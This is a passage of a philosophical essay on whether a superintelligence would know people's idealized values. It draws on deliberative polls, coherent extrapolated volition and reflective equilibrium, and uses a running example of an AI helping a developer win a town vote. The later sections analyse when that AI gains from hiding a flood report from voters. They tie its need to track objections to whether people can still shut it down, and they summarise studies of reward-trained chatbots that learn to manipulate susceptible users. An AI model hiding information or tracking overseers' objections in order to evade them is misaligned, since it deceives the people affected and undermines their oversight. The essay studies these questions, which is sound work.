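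Some of the best evidence on the first two premises comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue given time to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they repeat the survey.

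In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters did this over a long weekend in Philadelphia. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports large changes in support for some proposals and none for others:

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Military support for Taiwan if China invades | 35% | 69% |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
| Grants for community land trusts | 66% | 44% |
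| Free tuition at public colleges | 60% | 46% |
| Term limits for state legislators | 78% | 78% |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 28% | 28% |

People change their minds when they reason together, but their values may stay the same. In a deliberative poll, support for free tuition fell as participants discussed what it would do to university budgets and heard that many lower-income students already get financial aid. Someone could switch sides after learning this without caring any more or less about poor students. Much of what a deliberative poll uncovers may therefore be informed objections, which an agent could predict without knowing how anyone's values would develop.

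It is also unclear how much of the change comes from reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterward, although he allows that other people's arguments can change someone's intuitions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, is consistent with reasons causing some of the change. The support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they justified it well. In earlier polls, participants who received the information but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. An agent predicting the outcome of a discussion would therefore need to know which arguments are good, who will speak up, and whom the others will listen to.

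The second premise is that people's conclusions affect what happens, but often they don't affect policy. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, observes that over three decades, very well-run deliberations have often produced thoughtful recommendations that had no effect, while more modest deliberations sometimes changed policy. Kangro, in *The Impact of Deliberative Participation in Central and Eastern Europe*, found that citizens' deliberations on climate and energy in Estonia and Poland changed how people thought about the issues more than they changed what governments did. An agent trying to predict legislation might therefore do better to study legislators than citizens' deliberations.

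The conclusions may not last, either. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed 523 American voters who had deliberated in Dallas in September 2019. The weekend had brought Republicans and Democrats closer together on 20 of 26 highly partisan proposals. Ten months later their views had largely moved back, and the effect seemed to have disappeared when they were compared with a control group. Yet just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by only 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to a lasting increase in political engagement. Someone predicting the participants' votes would have needed to know that the weekend would make them more engaged. The policy conclusions they reached in Dallas would have been a poor guide even to their policy views the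 following summer.

### From a weekend to the end of reflection

Ordinary moral discussion differs from the ideal kind in more than length, but under the fourth premise idealized values come from more of the same reasoning. People get tired, defer to confident speakers and avoid conclusions that would embarrass them in front of their friends. A reader's comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* suggests that competition for status shapes many moral views and may make people want to protect those views from further reflection. Someone in that position might never carry her reasoning any further, in which case an accurate forecast of it would also stop there.

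A defender can reply that a model accurate for short deliberations may also be accurate for long ones. An agent that understood how arguments, tiredness and status each affect Ruth's opinion about the park could work out what she would think with more arguments and without the effects of tiredness and status. This is a good reply if the agent has learned what causes her to change her mind. If it has only learned how far opinions usually move in a weekend, it may be badly wrong about what she would think after longer deliberation.

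Suppose each weekend of discussion moves a town's support for a proposal a fixed fraction of the way toward the level where it would finally settle. Support starts at 40 percent and reaches 50 after one weekend. It could be moving half the remaining distance toward 60 percent each weekend, or a fifth of the remaining distance toward 90. After a second weekend, support would be at 55 percent in the first case and 58 in the second. A forecaster who only needs to be within three points could assume either, even though the final levels differ by 30 points. The forecaster would need to know which is right only to predict support much later, such as after the tenth weekend, when it would be about 60 percent in the first case and 85 in the second.

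Even a perfect causal model leaves something out. To remove the distortions from Ruth's reasoning, the agent has to decide which influences are distortions. If she gives up a principle because a friend is hurt by it, she may have caved in to social pressure or she may have learned something about the principle. The agent can predict the change either way. It needs a standard of good reflection to say whether the change belongs in her idealized values, and forecasting her behavior doesn't require one. (It could predict which standard she would endorse, but only if it had some reason to ask.)

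### How far ahead a forecast is useful

An agent needs to predict only the moral conclusions that people will reach in time to affect its plans. The AI that wants the town's land has little reason to predict the opinions residents will form after the sale is final. The best reply to this point about limited horizons is that an AI that expected to live among people for centuries, and to depend on their cooperation, would have a much stronger reason to think about moral change. The merchant's case supports this reply.

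But the merchant needed to know only roughly when Parliament would act and what it would do. He didn't need to know whether the British would eventually decide that planters owed compensation to the people they had enslaved, unless that would happen in time to affect his profits. He might also have predicted Parliament's actions fairly well from the growing number of petitions, without working out why the arguments were persuasive. Under the third premise, an agent must forecast people's conclusions, but it can sometimes do that from trends alone.

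A long-lived agent can also keep revising its forecasts. It doesn't have to work out now what people will think in two hundred years if it can wait and see how their views develop over the next twenty. It has a reason to look further ahead when it faces a decision it can't reverse, such as building something that later generations might want to tear down, but even then it only needs to predict what people will actually come to think. It no longer has that reason if it expects to be beyond human control within thirty years.

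### Discussions that the agent can influence

An agent that can influence a discussion, rather than only watch it, needs to predict where the discussion will go under that influence. This may be much easier than predicting where it would have gone otherwise. Suppose the AI behind the developer could get the council to hold a single public meeting, only about property taxes. The AI would need to know how residents react to an evening about taxes. It wouldn't need to know what they would decide after a year of discussing whatever they thought important, which is much harder to predict.

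Leaving people alone is also an option, and the agent has to predict its result to compare it with the others, but the comparison may not be worth much. Suppose steering the discussion gets the sale approved with probability 0.9 and uses resources worth 0.05 of a win, for a net value of 0.85. If left alone, the residents are certain either to approve the sale or to reject it, and the AI thinks the two are equally likely. If it knew which, it would leave them alone in the first case and steer in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. Knowing how the residents would vote if left alone is therefore worth 0.075 of a win. If steering were perfectly reliable and used no resources, this knowledge would be worth nothing.

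An AI can also move opinion in some of the same directions as deliberation without predicting the results of deliberation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots for about ten minutes. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, but not among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel instead. Presumably the chatbots raised some of the same considerations as the polls' briefings and experts. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Nobody had told these chatbots to push people in a particular direction, but an AI meant to produce a particular result could choose which considerations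 to leave out.

### Simulations that an agent has no reason to run

A superintelligence might be able to simulate years of careful reflection by a whole town, but it would know the town's idealized values only if it ran the simulation. A defender of the argument could say that an agent with vast computing power would run it anyway, in case the result was useful. That seems plausible for short and simple reflections. For example, the agent might predict what residents would think if they read the engineers' report, because someone might leak the report.

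Long reflection is different, because the agent would first have to decide what to simulate. It would have to choose what people read, whom they talk to and how long they have, and different choices might lead to different conclusions. An agent that wants to predict events would choose the conditions it thinks are most likely to occur. One that wanted to know idealized values would choose the conditions under which people reflect well, and an agent indifferent to people has no evident reason to be interested in those. (Whether all good conditions would lead to the same conclusions is a further question.)

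Designers could give an AI such a reason by building the forecast into its goal. They would tell it to value whatever people would choose under some idealized conditions, instead of listing what it should value. Philosophers and AI researchers call this approach *indirect normativity*.

### What coherent extrapolated volition asks an AI to compute

The best-known proposal of this kind, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is that the first superintelligence should act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they hope to be and had spent longer growing up together.

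In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is really acting from hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. It also finds that he hopes to stop hating anyone, and that this hope will grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

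An AI whose only task was to predict whether Steve would be alive next week might look at the same facts about Fred, then calculate what Fred will do with the hatred he has. It would not need the calculation about a Fred with less hatred, unless it was also evaluating whether to calm him down.

To compute a coherent extrapolated volition, the AI needs a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to project how that person would change by learning, thinking, becoming more like the person they wish to be and talking with others who are changing too. It also has to decide which social influences to include. Yudkowsky suggests that people might not want the extrapolation to seek out the most appealing trash-talk TV. For each result, the AI estimates three quantities:

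- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Finally, it looks for strong wishes that many people share and few oppose.

Yudkowsky did not assume this would always be possible. He thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict in the real world, though no more so than one person's volition. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI is supposed to leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should stop or call its programmers rather than guess. He also thought the AI should need less certainty to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons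 no one today could understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

He called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, mainly because he had mixed up two purposes. He now wanted the extrapolation only as a first step, to find out what kind of AI or institution people would choose to replace it. That makes the forecast harder in one way, since most people today have no opinion about how to design a superintelligence. Yudkowsky says that a hunter-gatherer named Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and that Freds whose lives had gone differently would give different answers.

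### Christiano's version

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely. He described the result as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The idea is to define the AI's goal as the output of a hypothetical process. The designers use detailed data about a particular person's brain to define that person mathematically. They then define what would happen if the person had an enormous amount of time and computing power in a simulated environment and had to write down a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever function the person would write.

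No physical computer could run this process from start to finish, so the AI would have to reason about the output without computing it, much as you can tell that the product of a million even numbers is even without multiplying them. The AI might become confident fairly early that the person would not rank human extinction highly, while remaining unsure about nearly everything else.

Yudkowsky's AI has to extrapolate everyone's values and find where they agree. Christiano's has to predict what one person would write, and that person decides how to reflect and whether to simulate or consult others. In both proposals, the AI has a reason to learn idealized values because its designers have made them its goal. If the proposals could work, that would support the claim that a superintelligence *could* forecast idealized values, but it would not show that an AI with some other goal would do so.

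### Whether language models can forecast considered judgments

Language models have done badly in recent comparisons with real deliberations. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models from 2025 or earlier play the participants in the Dallas poll, using 13 facts about each person. The simulated voters answered the survey questions, read balanced briefings and answered again. The real participants had become less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50. Those of Claude, Gemini and Llama became less hostile by between 1.04 and 1.42, about five to seven times the real change, and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

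For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles on topics such as pasta and chess. Both models' simulated voters still became less hostile by 0.75, so the models could produce a large change of opinion without any relevant information. However, the real participants spent a weekend talking, while the simulated ones only read. People who only read briefings tend not to change their minds, so DeepSeek's result may be about right for what it simulated.

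In 2017, a South Korean panel deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panelists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at first, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents and had them debate the question in groups of six. With all six models they tried, a majority ended up against resuming, with support between 31 and 49 percent.

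The debates themselves made little difference. When the simulated citizens could see only their own earlier remarks, final support was within 9 points of what it had been with debate. They were less likely to accept an argument from another participant than one with no stated source, but 81 to 93 percent switched sides when told that the argument was their own. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports another difference between groups of language models and human groups. Across 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies, the models' views began about a third as diverse as those of human participants and then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

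These results count against current models being able to simulate deliberation. But a model that plays individual participants badly might still predict the result of a new deliberation quite well as an outside observer. There is little published evidence on this. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. That result was presumably in their training data, so they didn't have to forecast it.

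A fair test would need cases where opinions changed a lot. In both of these polls, a prediction of no change would have been more accurate than nearly all the simulations, missing by about 0.2 points on the hostility scale and about 2 percentage points on the reactors. The same prediction would have missed the change on Taiwan in Pennsylvania by 34 percentage points. Researchers could ask models for predictions before the next such poll and score them afterward. They can't score predictions of idealized values this way, because nobody has a record of what people conclude after decades of reflecting well.

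## Whether idealized values are definite enough to be known

If there were a definite fact about what Ruth would value after reflecting well, the lack of a record would be only a practical difficulty. An AI might infer that fact, much as astronomers infer the mass of a planet nobody has visited. Philosophers have several accounts of what such a fact would consist of, which differ on whose reflection counts and under what conditions. Critics argue that even a single account can fail to give one answer.

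The accounts appeal to better conditions because people, like Fred with his diamond, can want things by mistake. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

### Four accounts and what an AI would have to compute

**Firth's ideal observer.** Roderick Firth held in 1952 that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral facts because including them would make the definition circular. On such theories, the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, the observer's approval makes the act right rather than detecting a rightness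 that was already there.

An AI using this account would have to predict the reactions of a normal person who knows everything, and it has no data on anyone like that. It would also learn very little about Ruth, since she isn't that person.

On Peter Railton's account, what is good for Ruth is whatever Ruth+ would want Ruth to want, given that Ruth herself will stay as she is. Ruth+ has Ruth's history and temperament, but also has full information and makes no errors in reasoning. To find out what Ruth+ would want, an AI would need a model of Ruth's mind that stays accurate when she knows vastly more. Predicting Ruth's reaction to the engineers' report means adding one fact to what she knows, but predicting what Ruth+ would want means adding every fact, including what each life open to her would be like.

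Michael Smith also appeals to a better informed and more rational version of the person, an idea that Suikkanen's *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness* adapts into a theory of happiness. Smith adds that all fully rational people would agree about what to want for someone in Ruth's circumstances. If so, an AI could idealize Ruth, her sister or the developer and get the same answer, and most of what is peculiar to Ruth's mind would not affect it. Smith accepts that without this agreement there would be no moral facts of the kind he has in mind.

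**Rawls's reflective equilibrium.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls's method starts with judgments that you made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. You look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one or the other, and you keep revising until your principles and judgments agree. In the *wide* version you also consider every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, though Rawls doubted that anyone could finish. An AI would have to predict each of Ruth's revisions in turn, including whether she would change the principle or the judgment, and each revision could depend on the earlier ones.

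### Whether one person could compare all her possible lives

Railton's advisor has to know what Ruth's possible lives are like to choose among them. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* by asking how the advisor would learn what the lives are like. If she only reads about a life, she may miss what it is like to live it. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her memories change what the later ones are like. Someone who remembers twenty years at sea can't experience Ruth's life as a woman who never left town and never wondered about leaving. Forgetting each life before starting the next avoids that problem, but then her verdict may depend on when you ask her, and it isn't clear which verdict counts.

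Connie Rosati raised two further problems in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that Ruth may not care what her advisor wants, because the advisor must have every feeling needed to appreciate the options and Ruth may lack some of them. The other is that choosing a life, unlike choosing an ice cream flavor, can turn you into a person with different tastes. A life of close attention to other people and a life of obtuseness each take a certain sort of person to appreciate. An advisor who could fully appreciate both might have no character of her own left to base a preference on.

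Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections don't apply to accounts that require less, such as what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. An AI could model a well-informed Ruth much more easily than an omniscient one. But an account that adds less to what Ruth knows now also comes closer to her informed objections.

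Gwern replies that Sobel demands an advisor who never makes a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other way of judging lives. This reply works only if there is something for the advisor to be mistaken about. David Enoch argued in 2005 that we check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch read, the watch couldn't be wrong. Likewise, if the advisor's preference is what makes a life better for Ruth, an advisor with different preferences isn't making a mistake.

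There does seem to be an independent fact about one part of a life's value, which is how good the life feels. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, considers only this part and has the advisor compare lives in pairs. A life earns two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose life X feels about as good as Y, and Y about as good as Z, but X feels clearly better than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the advisor gets a ranking even though she can't tell which of two neighboring lives feels better. An AI might be able to learn this ranking, but it still wouldn't have learned how much weight Ruth would give, on reflection, to feeling good.

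### The same two arguments in a different order

Even if Ruth could reflect perfectly as herself, her conclusion might depend on how her reflection proceeded. Suppose she starts with no firm view about selling the park and will hear two arguments. The *gift argument* is that a town that accepts land on certain terms is bound by them, so the town should keep the park. The *need argument* is that no generation may bind a later one at the expense of its poorer members, so the town should sell.

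Suppose the gift argument has a strength of 1.0 for her and the need argument 1.2. She accepts whichever she hears first, and then changes sides only for an argument at least 1.5 times as strong as the one she has accepted.

If she hears the gift argument first, the need argument would have to reach 1.5 to move her, and it doesn't. She concludes that the town should help its poorer residents in some way that doesn't break the terms of a gift. If she hears the need argument first, she concludes that gifts bind a town only until living people need the land more. Both views are consistent, and they are stable because hearing either argument again changes nothing. In each case she can also explain what was wrong with the argument she rejected.

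Someone might say that Ruth is just being stubborn, and that good reflection would drop the 1.5. The result depends on whether she does:

| How much stronger a new argument must be | Gift argument first | Need argument first |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as strong | Keep the park | Sell the park |
| Stronger by any amount | Sell the park | Sell the park |

Philosophers disagree about whether the commitments a person starts with deserve a presumption in their favor. Catherine Elgin thinks they deserve some, while Michael DePaul's version of the method gives them none and allows for something like a conversion. A presumption like Elgin's could also extend to views the person adopts along the way. Dropping the 1.5 removes the effect of order only because I fixed the two strengths in advance.

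 In practice, having accepted the gift argument could make the need argument seem weaker when she hears it.

Order would not matter if one argument were much stronger than the other. At a strength of 1.6, the need argument would win whichever came first. So the example gives reason to expect branching only on questions where a person finds the considerations fairly evenly matched. Rawls conceded that the course of someone's reflection might affect the principles she settles on, and that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about them. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

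### Who chooses the procedure

A procedure for reflecting has to settle more than the order of arguments. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods and no bad logic. Whether her idealized values are selfish depends on whether reflecting well includes reading it. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but her present self might call it brainwashing.

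More information doesn't obviously settle which of them is right, and it doesn't settle how to trade off the aims of reflection against each other. In 2021 Claus Beisbart and colleagues turned reflective equilibrium into a formal model that scores each combination of judgments and principles by how well the principles account for the judgments, how simple and broad the principles are, and how faithful the judgments remain to the original ones. Suppose the principles in Ruth's two final views account for her judgments equally well. Keeping the park scores 0.4 for simplicity and 0.9 for faithfulness, and selling it scores 0.8 and 0.6. If simplicity has a weight of 0.3 and faithfulness 0.7, keeping the park wins by 0.75 to 0.66. If the weights are swapped, selling it wins by 0.74 to 0.55.

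Ruth could choose the weights herself, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the park, and she could also be wrong about it. Some people, for example, would choose to stop thinking very early. You could instead use the procedure she would choose after reflecting well, but to identify that procedure you must already know what reflecting well is. Carlsmith points out that it isn't enough for a person to approve of the procedure afterward, because one that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also leave her glad she had gone through it.

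### What there would be for an AI to know

If all reasonable procedures lead Ruth to the same answer, an AI that could accurately simulate any of them would find it. People seem to have this case in mind when they say that a superintelligence would know what we would want on reflection.

If different procedures for reflection would lead Ruth to different values, the most an AI could know is which procedure leads to which values. The number of procedures could be very large, since ten arguments alone can be presented in 3,628,800 orders. An AI that knew every outcome would know everything there is to predict about Ruth's reflection, but it still couldn't name her idealized values without deciding which procedures count. That decision is a value judgment, even if the AI makes it by predicting which procedure she would pick today.

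The AI helping the developer doesn't need to make that judgment. It can use the map to work out that Ruth should get the leaflet about her poorer neighbors before anyone reminds her of the gift.

There may also be no answer to what a person would want if they understood more, especially about things far beyond their current understanding. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans devoted to doing what ants want. A council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. If the council settled on maximizing the ants' pleasure, that choice would probably reflect the council's own opinion about what is good for ants.

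If there is no single answer to what we would ultimately want, an AI that can't give one isn't missing any knowledge. Similarly, a chess program that can't name the single best move has no gap in its knowledge if three moves are tied for best. The claim that a superintelligence would know our idealized values would then be false because there is no definite set of values to know, not because its intelligence is limited.

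Conitzer adds that if there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover them. Such facts would make morality definite whether or not the outcome of Ruth's reflection is definite. But an AI that knew them could infer what Ruth would value only if her reflection would lead her to the same conclusion.

### How much the branches share

A natural defense is that a person's possible idealized selves would agree about most of what matters. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he suggests that we might tolerate some vagueness about the rest. A commenter on Gwern's outline similarly argues that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, those two lives may be incomparable, but she can still rank plenty of others. Another commenter easily prefers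 a day with a good book to a day of beatings from angry baboons.

Computer simulations provide some support for this. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a formal model of reflective equilibrium increased agreement but did not produce unique results. Because the reasoners were simulated, this shows only that reflection can bring views closer without making them the same.

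Suppose an AI simulates 100 ways Ruth might reflect. In 55 she decides to keep the park and in 45 she decides to sell it, but in all 100 she condemns hiding the flood report from the voters. The AI then knows that hiding the report goes against her idealized values. It would be wrong to conclude that those values also slightly favor keeping the park, because the 55 depends on how the AI divided up the ways of reflecting. Counting a week of reading and two weeks of reading as separate ways could reverse the majority.

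The defense therefore works best for disasters and cruelties, but an AI would seldom need to simulate long reflection on those questions. Ruth already objects to flooded kitchens, or would as soon as she read the report. The AI would learn something new from her idealized values mainly where her present views are unsettled or mistaken, and the branches are most likely to diverge on the unsettled questions. The shared core also depends on which procedures are on the list. If one of them produces paperclip enthusiasts, very little is common to the results of all the procedures.

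It also matters how much is at stake outside the core. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare a mostly great future to a small, distant island. They think people are most likely to reach it by agreeing partly about ethics and then trading or compromising over the rest. If such a future is that hard to find, an AI could know everything our reflective selves would agree on, and avoid every outcome they would all reject, but still not know enough to find it.

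## What deceiving people requires knowing about their objections

Ruth would condemn anyone who hid the flood report from the town's voters, but the AI behind the developer gains if the voters never read it. To see that the report is worth hiding, the AI seems to need some idea of what the voters would object to. Knowing people's values may therefore be more useful to an agent indifferent to them when it deceives them than when it only predicts what they will do.

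Deceiving someone doesn't in itself require knowing what they would mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that you know or believe to be false. This definition doesn't depend on what the deceived person wants. Some philosophers would also say that a man deceives his friend if he convinces him a bridge is safe, with no idea whether it is, and it turns out not to be. In the same way, the AI could assure voters that the sale will do no harm without looking into drainage. It would then deceive them about something they would object to, without knowing that there was a problem.

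Keeping the report from the voters may leave them with no belief about drainage. Some philosophers call this negative deception, while others say it keeps people in the dark without deceiving them. One of the encyclopedia's examples is hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone won't learn of a distant earthquake that harmed no one. You could do that without knowing whether they would have cared. Objections become relevant when an agent could hide many things and has to choose which are worth the effort.

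### Four things to know about an objection

With three weeks to go before the vote, the AI might know any of four things about Ruth and the report:

1. that she would object if she read it
2. what would bring it to her notice, such as an engineer talking to a reporter or a neighbor asking the council where the rainwater will go
3. what she would do about it, which might be to organize her street, or only to complain to her sister and vote yes anyway
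4. why she objects, whether because of her sister's kitchen or because the council kept the report from her

An agent can know some of these without the others. For instance, the AI might be sure that Ruth would be furious but have no idea whether she would act on it.

In a setting that never changes, an agent may not need to know separately how many people would mind being deceived, how many of those notice, and how many of those complain. Suppose a hotel adds a $15 charge to every bill, and 3 percent of guests ask for their money back. The hotel can see that the charge makes money without knowing how that 3 percent comes about. The figure would be the same if 60 percent of guests would mind, a tenth of those notice and half of those complain, or if only 6 percent would mind, all of them notice and half complain.

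The difference matters once a travel site starts listing every hotel's extra charges, so that all guests notice them. Complaints then rise to 30 percent in the first case and stay at 3 percent in the second. To predict this, the hotel has to know how many guests would object, what makes them notice, and how many of those who notice will act.

The hotel may still not need to know why guests object to the charge. Knowing why becomes useful when a guest asks something new, such as what the charge is for. Some guests mind the money and others mind the surprise, and an answer that satisfies one group may annoy the other. Even then, the hotel needs to understand their reasons only well enough to answer the questions guests are likely to ask.

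### From informed objections toward idealized values

Deception offers a promising argument that a superintelligence would know our values. An AI can't simply record people's reactions to what it is hiding from them, because they haven't reacted yet. It has to imagine how Ruth would react if she had read the report, which takes it beyond her current preferences. Railton and Yudkowsky also begin their accounts of idealized values by imagining people with more information.

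An agent with thousands of things to hide would have to do this repeatedly, so it would need a general understanding of what people care about. It could use that understanding to work out much of what a fully informed Ruth would want.

Training could push in the same direction. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines developers using human feedback to train one model on tasks as different as software development, novel-writing and game play. Such a model would meet human objections on many subjects, so it would need more than a record of one kind of complaint, which was enough for the hotel.

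The argument shows that an agent that hides things selectively, in changing conditions, has to know more than what people want now. But an informed objection can be very different from what someone would think after reflecting. Ruth might be furious on the day she reads the report and decide a year later that the tax cut is worth a flood every ten years, provided the developer pays for the damage. The AI has to foresee her fury, because that could stop the sale. It also doesn't need to know how she would react to all the facts at once. If the report could leak while the town's plan for new storm drains stayed secret, the AI needs to know how she would react to the report alone.

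The AI also has to foresee objections that rest on mistakes. Suppose many residents would turn against the sale if they heard a false rumor that data centers poison tap water. The AI has a reason to avoid mentioning water in the campaign, even though they would drop the objection if they were better informed. But it has no reason to hide plans that would trouble people only after years of thought. A list of everything it kept quiet about would therefore include harmless things that sound bad and leave out harms that people are slow to recognize.

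### Hiding everything

An agent that hides every fact doesn't have to work out which ones people would object to. If the developer publishes no engineering documents, the flood report stays hidden, along with dozens of documents that nobody would object to.

Suppose there is an even chance that residents would object to any given document. Keeping it quiet lowers the chance that they learn what it contains by 0.6, and takes effort worth 0.06 of a win. If they learn of something they object to, they stop the sale with probability *a*. Hiding an objectionable document then saves the AI 0.6*a* of a win, and hiding any other document saves nothing. Treating each document separately, the average gain per document, compared with hiding nothing, is:

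| Chance that objecting residents stop the sale (*a*) | Hide everything | Hide only what they would object to | Value of knowing which documents those are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | −0.045 | −0.015 | 0 |

When residents have an even chance of stopping the sale, an AI that knows what they would object to does only slightly better than one that hides everything. The difference of 0.03 comes from the effort the second AI wastes hiding harmless documents. If hiding took no effort, the two would do equally well.

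Secrecy is rarely that harmless to a developer, though, because people grow suspicious of one who won't answer questions. If each hidden document lost the developer enough trust to cancel 0.2 of a win, hiding everything would be worse than hiding nothing when *a* is 0.5, and knowing which documents to hide would be worth 0.05. An AI that people expect to explain itself all day is probably in this position. The option of hiding everything therefore weakens the argument that deceiving people requires detailed knowledge of their objections, but doesn't refute it.

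### Why the need depends on power

In the bottom row of the table, residents object to the same documents but can hardly ever stop the sale. Hiding anything is then not worth the AI's effort, so knowing what residents would object to doesn't help it.

A small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the same dependence. A defender, who may be strong or weak, either holds its ground or retreats, and its opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender therefore holds its ground, and the opponent wrongly believes that it is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak defender would have no reason to mislead it and would honestly retreat.

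An agent that people can still shut down has to guard against any objection that could end its plans, even an unlikely one. It has to know which of its actions would alarm people, what might lead them to investigate, and how alarmed they would have to be to act. Knowing why they would object is also of some use, since its operators can ask questions it has never heard before.

An agent that people can't stop doesn't need to know what they would object to in order to protect its plans. It might keep what it learned about their objections while they still had power over it. But those objections change with people's circumstances, and the agent would have little reason to keep its knowledge up to date.

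People might lose power unevenly, and the agent would then have to keep track of objections only from those who still had some. If it relied on a few thousand technicians to run its power stations, it would need to know what they would object to, but not what Ruth would. Similarly, the AI in Ruth's town already has reason to learn the objections of voters, but much less reason to learn those of their children, who will live with the floods for longest.

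Even powerful people can't act on an objection they never get the chance to form. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers AI systems trained on the judgments of people who see only part of what happens, so training rewards whatever looks good to those people. The paper proves that if the behavior this favors falls short of the best possible, then compared with the best, it must lead people to overestimate the results more, sacrifice real results to make good work more visible, or both. Ratings contain no penalty for something evaluators would have hated but could not have noticed or suspected, so this training gives a system no reason to learn about that objection.

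### What AI models have learned about objections

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained to get good ratings from simulated users, with another language model supplying the ratings. In one setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking, and some would give good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2 percent of users would do so, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while treating the others appropriately.

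The chatbot could learn to target users who wouldn't object to bad advice without learning why they wouldn't object. In the first experiment, it had background information about each user, and the susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on its advice. In a second experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the profiles about gullibility. The information about gullibility seems to have slowed its learning, and Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a model more careful with that user.

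So in both experiments, the chatbot needed only the third kind of knowledge, what people would do, and of that only which users would give a high rating. It didn't have to predict whether these users would object to how it treated others, because they never found out.

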